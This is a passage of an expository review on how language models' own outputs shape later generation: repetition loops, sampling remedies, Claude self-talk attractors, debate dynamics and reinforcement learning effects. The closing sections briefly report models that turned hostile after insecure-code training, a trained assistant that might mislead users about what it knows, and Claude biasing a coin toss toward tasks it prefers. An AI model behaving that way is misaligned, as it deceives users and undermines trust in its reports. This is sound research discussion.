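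Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers more than likely continuations. The models also reasoned afresh at each turn, because the system removed their earlier reasoning, and their new reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers.

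Other tests give some support to the second explanation. Removing the earlier turns from the context also reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason, but asking them to check their answers helped only partly. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, so written reasoning alone isn't enough to prevent it. The result comes from one family of models on a task where each turn needs only the last total and a new number. If a model must build on a long series of its own decisions, it may not be able to ignore them.

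### Answers that depend on a few tokens

If some tokens matter much more than others, one bad sample can spoil a whole answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) measured the entropy of Qwen3.5-9B's predictions as it answered questions. At most steps the entropy was close to zero, because grammar and the preceding words left little choice. It rose sharply at the few steps that determined what the answer would be about. In one example, the token chosen at an early peak made the answer about Britain, and the one chosen at a later peak led to the name "Nicola". When assistant models answered short questions, the decisive token was the first one in the answer.

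The paper also reports that larger Qwen and Llama models gave a wrong answer despite having learned the right one more often than smaller models did. A larger model learns more, but the program can still sample a token that leads to a wrong answer.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) examines what happens after that choice. Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. For 27 of the prompts, the model produced at least two correct and at least two false completions. Given "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", for example, it produced "Naypyidaw" three times and "Yangon", the former capital, 17 times. The text after "Yangon" described it as the largest city in Myanmar, which is true and consistent with the mistake.

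In 23 of the 25 cases analysed, the model's predictions for correct and false completions had clearly separated after the first token. Some separation is inevitable, since the contexts are identical before that token and differ after it. To test whether the outcome could still change, Akarlar copied the model's internal activity at one layer and one token from a correct run into a false one, and vice versa. At the most effective layers, this turned 87.5% of correct answers false but only 33.3% of false answers correct. Copying the activity at four successive tokens worked better than at one.

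Akarlar concludes that false answers are easy to fall into and hard to leave. A simpler explanation for much of this asymmetry is that the model rarely answers these prompts correctly. When Akarlar resampled them without any intervention, only 10.4% of the answers were correct, so any disturbance that made the model start over would usually not produce a correct answer. The comparison would be fairer on prompts that the model gets right about half the time. Each condition also had only 24 trials, and the 33.3% figure has an uncertainty range of 18% to 53%.

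Akarlar could also use the model's internal activity before it wrote anything to predict how often each prompt would lead to a false answer, with a correlation of 0.78. This correlation mostly reflected differences between types of prompt. Questions about invented treaties and scientists nearly always led to made-up answers, but the activity did not show which of those questions did so most often. The model has no correct fact to recall for such questions, so sampling a different first token is unlikely to help much.

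### Answers that turn bad midway

Some answers begin well and go wrong later. In *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), the physicists Johnson and Huo argue that attention alone can cause this. They reduce the network to a single attention operation and represent the prompt (A), good content (B) and bad content (D) as lists of numbers. The context is a weighted average of these lists. The next sentence is good or bad depending on whether B or D has the larger dot product with that average. A dot product grows when two lists point in similar directions and when their numbers are large.

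If A·B is larger than A·D, the answer starts with good content. But each good sentence then becomes part of the context. If B·D is larger than B·B, which can happen when the numbers in D are large, every good sentence moves the average towards bad content. Johnson and Huo's *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) gives a formula for the number of good sentences before the change. With a scaling factor set to 1, it is

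n* = (A·B − A·D) exp(A·B) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B)]

rounded up. Suppose A·B is 0.5, A·D is 0.3, B·B is 0.6 and B·D is 0.7. The result is 1.8, so the model writes two good sentences and then a bad one. This requires no random error, and the change would happen under greedy decoding too.

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, using questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" The formula correctly predicted whether bad content would come at once or after a delay in 16 of 18 cases, or in 15 of 16 (94%) without two borderline cases. Always guessing "at once" would have been right in 13 of the 18, so the formula's advantage comes from three cases. Only five cases involved anything other than an immediate bad answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about changes midway.

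The method also has trouble with negation, because "The Earth is not flat" has almost the same words as "The Earth is flat". Johnson and Huo acknowledge that their picture is extremely simplified and compare it to using a paper plane to explain aviation.

*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) added Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, which brought the total to 19 correct predictions out of 21. The paper also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people whom chatbots had harmed. The strongest predictor of a bad next reply was the share of earlier content that was bad, with an odds ratio of 4.7. A bad user message immediately before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7. Conversation length made almost no difference, with an odds ratio of 1.04, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed risk of irreversible error at every token.

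This pattern resembles self-conditioning, but nobody controlled the conversation history, so a user who keeps returning to a delusion could cause both the earlier bad replies and the next one. Researchers could repeat Sinha and colleagues' experiment on these conversations, replacing the chatbot's bad replies with good ones and leaving the user's messages unchanged. That would show how much of the effect comes from the chatbot's own earlier replies.

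## Repetition loops and conversations that settle into a pattern

Repetition is the most visible effect of a model's own text on what it writes next. Given an ordinary opening, a small base model that always picks the most likely token usually ends up repeating the same passage until the program stops it. Two chat models left to talk to each other can also fall into a pattern, such as trading thanks and emoji for many turns. Researchers often call these patterns attractors because a process enters them from many starting points and then stays, though the term may not strictly fit a text that keeps growing.

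These loops differ in what they feed back to the model. In ordinary generation, the program adds one token at a time and keeps everything before it. In a paraphrase loop, the program has the model rewrite a finished text, then replaces the old version with the new one as the next input. In a conversation between two models, each model's reply becomes the other's prompt. A pattern can therefore come from the model, the prompt, or the update rule, which determines what goes into the next input.

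### Why one repeat leads to another

Holtzman and colleagues (2019) described how models that pick the most likely continuation fall into repetition. Xu and colleagues (2022) measured the feedback behind it and found that the more often a sentence already appears in the context, the more likely the model is to write it again. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended the measurement to eleven newer open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They put up to 200 copies of a passage into the context and recorded the probability of each token that would continue the repetition. The odds in favour of continuing rose steeply over the first few copies, then more slowly in most models. After 200 copies, the median odds ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama 3.2 3B to about 66 million to 1 in Gemma 2 9B.

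Repeating earlier text is good prediction up to a point. A text that contains the same sentence three times is more likely to be a song, a log file or a broken web page than an essay, and in those the sentence often appears again. The model treats its own repeats as evidence about the source, just as the exact predictor did with "sun" and "rain". Researchers usually attribute the copying to induction heads, which are attention operations that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely.

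A repetition loop in a rollout ends only if the program samples a token that doesn't continue it, and each further repetition makes that less likely.

### The chance of leaving a loop

Farid tested two small base models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. With greedy decoding, each model fell into a repetition loop within 320 tokens on 37 of 40 prompts. The repeated passage was usually about a sentence long, with a median length of 23 tokens in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia.

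Greedy decoding can't leave such a loop while the repeated token keeps the highest score, but sampling can. Let Δ be the gap between the logit of the token that continues the loop and the logit of its best rival. At temperature T, the rival is exp(−Δ/T) times as likely as the loop token. If there is only one rival, the chance of leaving at that step is

p(leave) = exp(−Δ/T) / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

While a loop continues, the context is known in advance, so the logits from one greedy run are enough to calculate the chance of leaving at any temperature. The smallest gap in each cycle matters most, since that is where the loop is weakest. In GPT-2, the median of this smallest gap was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. With a single rival, those gaps would give the following chances of leaving:

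| Cycle | Gap | T = 0.3 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.36 | 23% | 33% | 39% |
| 6th | 2.33 | 0.04% | 0.9% | 5% |
| 20th | 3.63 | 0.0006% | 0.07% | 1% |

Farid compares this to the Arrhenius law in chemistry, under which the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy barrier divided by the temperature. Real loops have many possible exits, but at low temperatures their measured chances of leaving followed the same law. The barrier estimated from those chances typically differed from the measured gap by 6–7%. As Farid acknowledges, this follows almost directly from the softmax formula, so it is not much of a discovery about language models. The softmax does not require the gap to grow, however, so its growth is a discovery about the models. The gap was larger in the sixth cycle than in the second in all 36 GPT-2 loops compared, and in 35 of 37 Pythia loops.

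How the gap grows determines whether a loop can last forever. If it grew by a fixed amount per cycle, the chance of leaving would shrink so fast that some rollouts would never get out at any temperature. Slower growth gives a threshold. If the gap in cycle c were γ ln c, the chance of leaving in that cycle would be roughly

exp(−γ ln c / T) = c^(−γ/T)

A rollout could stay in the loop forever only if the sum of these chances over all future cycles is finite, which requires T to be below γ. If the gap levels off instead, the chance of leaving in each cycle stops falling, and the model is certain to leave eventually.

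Levelling off gave the best fit for 21 of the 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of the 37 Pythia loops. Even if a model would eventually leave a loop, the program may stop first. A typical GPT-2 loop has a 50% chance of lasting one more cycle at a temperature of 0.67, and the same chance of lasting 1,024 more at 0.40. Loops were harder to escape in larger models. In the Pythia family, the temperature at which half of loops would survive 16 cycles rose from 0.43 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.64 for the one-billion-parameter model.

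Raising the temperature prevents loops but soon makes the text incoherent. At a temperature of 0.3, 68% of GPT-2's rollouts ended in a loop, and at 0.9 or above none did. Greenblatt's impression that models often repeat themselves at temperature 1 therefore doesn't hold for these models, at least over 200 tokens. Farid counted a text as coherent if it was no more repetitive than 95% of human passages and no more improbable, according to a second language model, than 90% of them, so a text that made no sense could still pass. By this measure, 82% of GPT-2's texts were coherent at 0.8, but fewer than a quarter were at 0.6 or 0.9.

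### Ways to stop a loop

Farid tried three automatic controls on GPT-2. The first raised the temperature whenever a loop began. Starting from a temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of looping rollouts from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still too repetitive. The second deleted the loop back to its first token and sampled again from there. At a temperature of 0.5, it removed every exact loop, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive. The third continually adjusted the temperature according to how repetitive and surprising the text was. It found the coherent range without having it set in advance, but only 21% to 83% of its texts were coherent, depending on the settings, so it did no better than a fixed temperature of 0.8.

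Farid argues that these controls change the randomness, but the context causes the repetition. This fits the first control well, since briefly raising the temperature gets the model out of the loop but leaves the repeated sentences in the context. It fits the second less well, because deleting the loop removes most of the repeats. Low temperature probably also contributes in the second case, as GPT-2 writes repetitive text at 0.5 even without an exact loop.

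Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, which can make a loop impossible to leave. In top-p sampling, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, and discards the rest. Once the token that continues the loop reaches that threshold on its own, it is the only candidate left. If this happens at every step of the repeated passage, the loop is locked. In Chen and Wang's tests, 71% to 100% of passages, depending on the model, were locked for the last ten copies measured, compared with none when top-p was not used.

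Removing top-p helps less than this suggests, because the chance of escaping a loop can still be tiny without it. Chen and Wang had two models write 360 structured texts each, such as tables and lists, at a temperature of 0.6. With the developers' recommended settings, which include top-p, Qwen3-4B looped until it hit the length limit 59 times, compared with 53 times with plain sampling. Llama 3.1 8B did so 54 times with the recommended settings and 40 times with plain sampling.

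A better remedy is to lower a token's score according to how much repetition it would continue. DRY, a method popular with people who run models on their own computers, subtracts an amount that grows exponentially with the length of the repeated passage. To avoid damaging formatting, it stops measuring that length at a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so a loop made of short lines never builds up a large penalty. Chen and Wang found 199 loops that survived DRY, and in every one, the longest stretch without one of these characters was at most seven tokens.

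They added a second penalty that depends on how many times the same continuation has already occurred. With their settings, it subtracts 0.8 from the logit after two occurrences and triples with each further one:

0.8, 2.4, 7.2, 21.6, 64.8

The largest measured lead of a loop token over unused tokens in any model was about 38, so the penalty exceeds it at the sixth occurrence. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, adding the penalty reduced the number of loops that reached the length limit from 150 to none. The texts also improved. Llama 3.1 8B produced 73% of the requested items, up from 66% with its default settings, and fewer were duplicates. But the penalty also suppresses repetition that users request. When users asked for word-for-word repetition, completion fell from above 90% to about 10%, both with DRY alone and with the added penalty.

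Repetition loops come partly from the model's tendency to copy earlier text. The update rule keeps every copy in the model's input, and the sampling settings affect how long the loop lasts. The prompt strongly affects whether a loop starts. With default settings, Qwen3-4B fell into loops in 21% of structured texts but in no ordinary prose.

Models that reason in writing can also get stuck without repeating themselves exactly. Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B 18 school mathematics problems, with 1,024 tokens for each. At a temperature of 0.6, which the model's developers recommend, it reached the answer to 61% of them. At 0.2, this fell to 28%, because the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens. A program that checks only for exact repetition would miss this. The sample is small, but DeepSeek similarly recommends a temperature between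 0.5 and 0.7 for its R1 reasoning model to avoid endless repetition and incoherence.

### Rewriting the same text again and again

Repetition occurs even in a paraphrase loop, where each new version replaces the last and old copies can't build up in the context. In work from 2025 that Farid reviews, repeated paraphrasing settled into a cycle in which the model alternated between two texts. The cycle persisted under random sampling, and also when the researchers varied the prompt and alternated between models, so it can't depend on one model's habits or one way of wording the request.

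If the model always picks the most likely token and the texts have a maximum length, the sequence must eventually enter a cycle, because there are finitely many possible texts and each completely determines the next. But this argument allows extremely long cycles. A cycle of two texts, which appears quickly and persists despite randomness, must have a more specific cause. One possibility is that models are much more likely to use a few ways of saying a given thing than any others, and when told to change the wording, they alternate between the two most likely.

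A different instruction can prevent the loop from settling at all. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) had the same model repeatedly paraphrase a text or repeatedly negate it, and tracked meaning by comparing each version's embedding with those of earlier versions. Under paraphrasing, the versions became more alike and stayed in a narrow region. Under negation, they kept moving and formed no stable group, although one might have expected the two-step cycle because two negations should cancel out.

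Tacheny saw no cycles in either case, which seems to conflict with the earlier work on paraphrasing. The conflict may come from how the outputs were measured. Two paraphrases that alternate forever have nearly the same meaning, so Tacheny's method would group them together and count the loop as settled. Comparing the exact wording would show the cycle.

Tacheny concludes that the prompt, not the model, controls how such a loop behaves. The experiment supports the claim about the prompt, since changing the instruction changed the outcome while the model and the update rule stayed the same. Showing that the model doesn't matter would require running the same instructions on several models.

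### Pushing a settled loop somewhere else

If a loop has settled, a small disturbance should not move it for long. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) tested this in 30-step loops, mainly with GPT-4o mini. In one version, each output was added to a growing transcript, and in another it replaced the previous text. Kaplanski inserted new text partway through, then grouped the results by meaning to see whether the loop ended in the same group as a matching run without the insertion.

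In the growing transcript, inserting about 40 tokens of well-chosen text, or roughly two sentences, was enough to make half of the runs end in a different group from the runs they were paired with. With 400 tokens, about 67% did. But when Kaplanski ran pairs of loops with no insertion, 35% of them ended in different groups from random sampling alone. The insertion therefore accounts for about 15 percentage points of the change at 40 tokens and 32 at 400.

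The procedure mostly explains why the loops that replaced their text looked much easier to redirect. Nearly all of them switched, but the inserted text had become the entire next input, so the old text was gone whatever the model did. When Kaplanski let the model read the insertion for one step without making it the new text, the switching rate fell to between 12% and 32%.

A loop can also move and then return. In the growing transcript, Kaplanski counted how often the insertion both knocked the loop out of its original group and left it outside that group at the end. The result depended on how much of the transcript the program kept:

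| Memory | Inserted text | Still outside the original group at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 400 tokens | 36% |
| Everything | 400 tokens | about 50% |
| Everything | 1,500 tokens | 75–80% |

Each output was about 600 characters long, so 20 of them fill the shorter memory. In most of those runs, the program dropped the inserted text before the final measurement. Whether a change of direction lasts therefore depends heavily on the update rule, even when the model and the inserted text are the same.

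A result that might have shown that some groups hold a loop more firmly than others nearly disappeared under closer checking. With full memory, doses above 1,500 tokens had seemed less effective at keeping the loop in the particular group it had moved to. About half of the effect came from recording the new group at the moment of insertion, when the transcript was mostly the inserted text rather than the model's response to it. When Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps, a drop of 14 percentage points shrank to 4, which could easily be chance.

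### Two copies of Claude

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), which describes the company's pre-release tests, reports on conversations between two copies of the model that were given almost no instructions. The prompts were open-ended, such as "You have complete freedom".

In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other at length, and by the 30th turn, most were writing about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji, or silence represented by blank space. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it did not train the model to behave this way. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation and "eternal" 54.

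A token-level loop can also occur within a longer pattern like this. One transcript contains 2,725 spiral emoji. The average across all 200 transcripts was 15, so this one accounts for about nine-tenths of the total. Most likely, the model got stuck repeating itself within a reply, as GPT-2 does.

The set-up contributed to the ending. When the copies could stop at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they had not reached the spiritual part. When they were forced to continue after saying goodbye, their context was full of farewells and gratitude, so more of the same was a likely continuation. But the same state also occurred without open prompts. In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations reached it within 50 turns. One of these began with plans for a hidden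 criminal network and ended with a title for the Buddha.

Anthropic has since run similar conversations with later models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the results in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the most notable endings for 200 conversations with each model:

| Model | Notable ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
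| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Single emoji | about 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to end | 55% |

The bliss ending disappeared from version 4.5 on. Since the procedure was the same for all the models, the differences must come from the models. But every row also describes a conversation in which the models had run out of things to say and could not stop, which suggests that the fixed length of 30 turns makes some kind of collapse likely. Mythos Preview even discussed this problem. A fair test would let each model end the conversation, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

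### Different models in debate

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) compared seven models from several companies in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. In some debates, two copies of one model argued opposite sides of a proposal. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the result reflected a model's way of talking more than the subject of the debate. The conversations began in the same region of the embedding space, then each model's conversations moved towards a different region.

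To show that these regions are distinct, they calculate a separation score for each model. It divides the average squared distance between that model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final replies. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score can never be below 1. The average squared distance between the points of two groups always equals the sum of the two spreads and the squared distance between their centres, so

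score = (W_A + W_B + D²) / W_A

where W_A and W_B are the spreads and D is the distance between the centres. Two groups that coincide exactly would score 2, and half of the reported scores are lower than that.

Changing one part of the set-up at a time gives better evidence. When both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", each model still moved towards its own region, so the debating roles did not create the pattern. Repeating selected debates with different random seeds also led to similar endpoints. A reader could notice differences between the models too, since Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 was the most negative and agreed least.

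Ko and Geiping then paired different models. On average, the two speakers' final replies were 24% closer together than when each model debated a copy of itself. Some models moved toward their partners more than others did. On a scale from 0, where a model ends up when talking with its own copy, to 1, where its partner ends up when talking with its own copy, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. (A model unaffected by its partner would still score slightly above 0, because its endpoint varies from run to run.) Claude Haiku's partners also commented on the conversation more than they did with their own copies. So the pattern in a mixed conversation depends on both models, but one can influence it much more than the other.

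### Virtuous and vicious cycles

Ko and Geiping cite the writer Scott Alexander's explanation of the bliss state, in which each copy of Claude responds to the other's friendliness with slightly more of its own. A small bias could then grow over many turns. The same process could also amplify hostility or despair.

A simple formula shows what would decide the direction. Suppose the warmth of each reply is a fixed multiple g of the warmth of the message it answers, plus a constant b for the model's own disposition:

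xₜ₊₁ = g xₜ + b

If g is 0.8, the conversation approaches a warmth of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 when b is 1 and −5 when b is −1. The model's disposition determines the ending, however rudely or politely the conversation opens. If g is above 1, the opening matters far more. With g at 1.2 and b at 0, an opening warmth of 1 grows to about 38 after 20 turns, and an opening warmth of −1 falls to about −38.

Nobody has measured these numbers for a real model, but the results for Claude Opus 4 look more like the case in which disposition dominates. Almost all of its open conversations went the same way, including some that began with harmful tasks. The debates also fit this case better than unlimited growth. Ko and Geiping asked the models for their opinion after each turn. When both copies had neutral roles, their opinions levelled off at a point that depended on the model instead of becoming steadily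 more extreme.

Conversations with people show signs of cycles toward both distress and happiness. Anthropic used an automated tool to screen 250,000 conversations from early testing of Claude Opus 4 and found signs of distress in the model's replies in 0.55% of them, and of great happiness in 0.71%. Repeated requests for harmful material were the most common cause of distress and seemed to turn ordinary refusals into distressed ones. Failed technical work was another cause, often together with a user's growing frustration, while successful troubleshooting was a common source of happiness. As with the replies to people whom chatbots had harmed, the user's persistence may explain much of the escalation.

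## What changes when models are trained on their own output

A base model is not trained on its own output. Janus thought this affected what goals the model could have. An agent that cared about predicting text well would try to make the text easier to predict, much as a weather forecaster who cared only about accuracy might move to a desert. Base training does not reward this, because the model cannot change the documents it has to predict.

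### Why steering towards easy text does not pay

Suppose half of the training documents with a given opening continue with "dog" and half with "nurse". After "dog", ten words are equally likely. After "nurse", the next word is always "spoke". A model with the right probabilities has an average loss of 0.69 on the first word and 1.15 on the second. If it raised the probability of "nurse" to 0.9, its own rollouts would become easier to predict, since only one in ten would contain "dog". But its loss on the first word would rise to 1.20, and its loss on the second would stay at 1.15, because half the documents would still continue with "dog".

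A reader replying to *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs* makes the same argument in general terms. In that post, Barnes corrects her earlier assumption that everything the network computes at one token serves the prediction of the next. Training also rewards the network for preparing information there that helps with later tokens. The reader agrees but points out that each prediction is scored separately, so skewing one to help another raises the loss. Another reader adds that a network has limited capacity and may predict the current token a little less well in order to prepare for later ones. This makes the prediction less precise but doesn't bias it towards text that is easy to predict.

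All this concerns what base training rewards. A network could still develop the habit by accident without raising its loss much, like the model with the extra marker token.

Janus contrasted language models with image generators trained to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. One generator of anime characters always hid their hands, because hands are hard to draw. It could do this because it was scored only on pictures it had generated. A language model can avoid difficult content in the same way once developers train it on its own output.

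### Scoring the whole rollout

In reinforcement learning, the training program gives the model a prompt, samples several complete responses and scores each one. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the better responses more likely and the tokens in the worse ones less likely. In simplified form, the two kinds of training move the weights in these directions:

base training: average over human texts of Σ ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

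reinforcement learning: average over the model's rollouts of (R − b) × Σ ∇ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that most quickly raises the quantity after it. R is the score of the rollout, and b is the average score for that prompt. In the second line, the model wrote the text itself, and every token gets the same score, including tokens sampled long before the step that decided the result.

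Suppose 80% of human solutions to some kind of problem start with a clever shortcut and 20% work through every case. A model gets the right answer 30% of the time when it starts with the shortcut and 90% when it starts with the cases. A good base model copies the human proportions, so 42% of its answers are right. Under reinforcement learning, rollouts that start with the cases score above 42% on average and the others score below it, so each round of training makes the case method more likely. If nothing else changes, the model ends up using the case method almost every time and gets nearly 90% of its answers right.

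The model has learned to write openings that it can continue well, which base models are not trained to do. It also predicts human text less accurately than before. Once it gives the shortcut a probability of only 1%, its average loss on the openings of human solutions has risen from 0.50 to 3.69.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best the model can then do is

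p_new(text) ∝ p_old(text) × exp(R / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and β is 0.5, every right answer gains a factor of 7.4 over every wrong one. The share of right answers rises from 42% to 84%, while 63% of solutions still start with the shortcut. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, so the trained model predicts as though it had received evidence that the answer is right. With a strong enough penalty, one can still describe it as a predictor that knows something extra about the text.

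After a model is trained on its own output, the numbers it gives to tokens no longer predict what a person would write, though they still give the rate at which each token will be sampled at temperature 1. A reader of *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* put this more broadly, writing that the numbers no longer correspond to the tokens' probabilities.

Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decides Claude Sonnet 4.5's task. Heads means a dice problem, which the model prefers, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply, which it avoids. When they had the model continue the message from the words "it came up", it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave each side about 50%. Claude's training after the base model has several parts, so this doesn't show that reinforcement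 learning alone caused the shift.

### Practice with its own mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own rollouts, which contain its errors. Teacher forcing leaves out these contexts, and their absence causes exposure bias. If responses that correct a mistake score higher than those that leave it uncorrected, the tokens that begin a correction become more likely.

Adding mistakes to ordinary training text would give models the same practice with less computation. One team used a similar method to stop a self-driving program from drifting out of its lane, shifting the camera view in training and teaching the program to steer back. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three small models on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the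 worked solutions, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The loss covered the admission and the correction but not the wrong step, so the models did not learn to make the errors.

Accuracy barely improved on multiplication, though two of the three models gained roughly 10% on Sudoku. The models learned to notice inserted errors, but they did much worse on errors made by a sibling model trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 noticed 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the sibling's. On multiplication, it noticed 78% of the sibling's errors but corrected only 40%, and often repeated the original mistake.

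The inserted errors included realistic ones. When Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 errors at each place where a sibling had gone wrong in multiplication, the sibling's exact error was among them in at least 95% of cases. They conclude that a model has to learn which errors it makes in which contexts, and that this helps explain the success of reinforcement learning, but they did not train a model with reinforcement learning for comparison.

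*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) attributes more of the change to the training text. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then checked whether the model still reached the right answer. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training succeeded 64.5% less often when the error was in their own reply. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message would recover from only 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap, so the models could often fix mistakes they would otherwise have left uncorrected.

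Most examples in the ordinary assistant training sets that Tsui examined contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training on just 5,306 examples of correction, without reinforcement learning, reduced the gap by 76%.

This can be reconciled with Wu and colleagues' findings, because Tsui's main test uses errors that the tested model did not make, and Wu's models also handled inserted errors well. When Tsui moved models' own errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So reluctance to correct their own text explains at most a small share of models' real mistakes. The models may be unable to recognize the rest, in which case adding "Wait" would help little.

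Reinforcement learning probably strengthens an existing habit of self-correction. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some self-correction in every model tested, from 7 to 671 billion parameters, including models not advertised as having this skill. Even a base model can write a correction, as DeepSeek-V3-Base did with "Wait, I'm overthinking". But self-correction worked better in some models than in others, and inserted errors lowered the accuracy of every model except R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. That fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that a history full of errors did not hurt models trained to reason.

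### Where the variety goes

In the example of the shortcut and the cases, reinforcement learning without a penalty removes a method that most people use. This suggests that it narrows a model's output, and much research has treated narrowing as its main side effect. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) proposes that narrowing can occur even when the scores are random, because likely answers appear in more rollouts and so receive more rewards by chance. According to the paper, this should happen mainly when training covers a narrow range of prompts that the base model already tends to answer correctly.

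Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models with published training data. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and calculated how far apart the responses were in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Version | Worked examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
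|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety in the first stage of training, which uses teacher forcing. The examples in that stage came from two other reasoning models, so the model learned to imitate a narrow range of writing. RL-Zero, which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, lost almost none of its variety. This is more surprising because the developers didn't penalize it for moving away from the earlier model.

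But RL-Zero may have kept its variety because the training changed it so little. Its variants solved between 49% and 61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning can also greatly reduce variety on a single task. On the same problems, it reduced the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's, as one successful method became dominant.

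Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. They found that 83% of the drop remained on a test of following formatting instructions, and 38% remained on a set of programming problems. In creative writing, 16 stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished models, but a model used as a judge chose the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time.

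Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning sometimes narrows a model's output. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists explanations based on the limits on each update, the design of the network and the course of training. It adds its own explanation, that random variation builds up over a long run and degrades the distribution that training aims for.

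### Whether the assistant is still a predicted character

Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model, in which a base model can simulate many characters and later training mostly refines its picture of one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about who is speaking. Models trained to insert security holes into code without being asked also began to express a wish to harm people. The same training did not have this effect when users openly asked for insecure code, since complying with such a request is not a sign of malice. In another experiment, models trained to use old-fashioned names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century.

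One reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, the reader argued, so the theory would also have fit a language model that stayed friendly after training on such code. The reader said that only predictions made in advance would be convincing. Marks and colleagues replied in the post's discussion that the training code looked deliberately harmful. The reader disagreed but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away.

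The persona selection model leaves open whether the network has any aims of its own. The network may be a neutral engine, with every goal belonging to a character, or it may be an agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Marks and colleagues describe a middle case, in which training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. For example, if developers reward an assistant for being well informed but also for denying that it knows about the 2024 Olympics, the network could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to switch, for that topic only, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. Either would mislead users, but the second character would not be lying, because it doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics.

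The coin test is consistent with several of these views. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, including the user's lines. But the test is evidence against the idea that a trained model is still only a predictor. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could weaken their account, though they saw no sign of this in 2025, when such training grew substantially. A defender of the scenario *AI 2027* replied that the distinction between the Assistant and the network is already breaking down, and that training on long tasks gradually distorts the character's goals until it resembles nobody in the original text.

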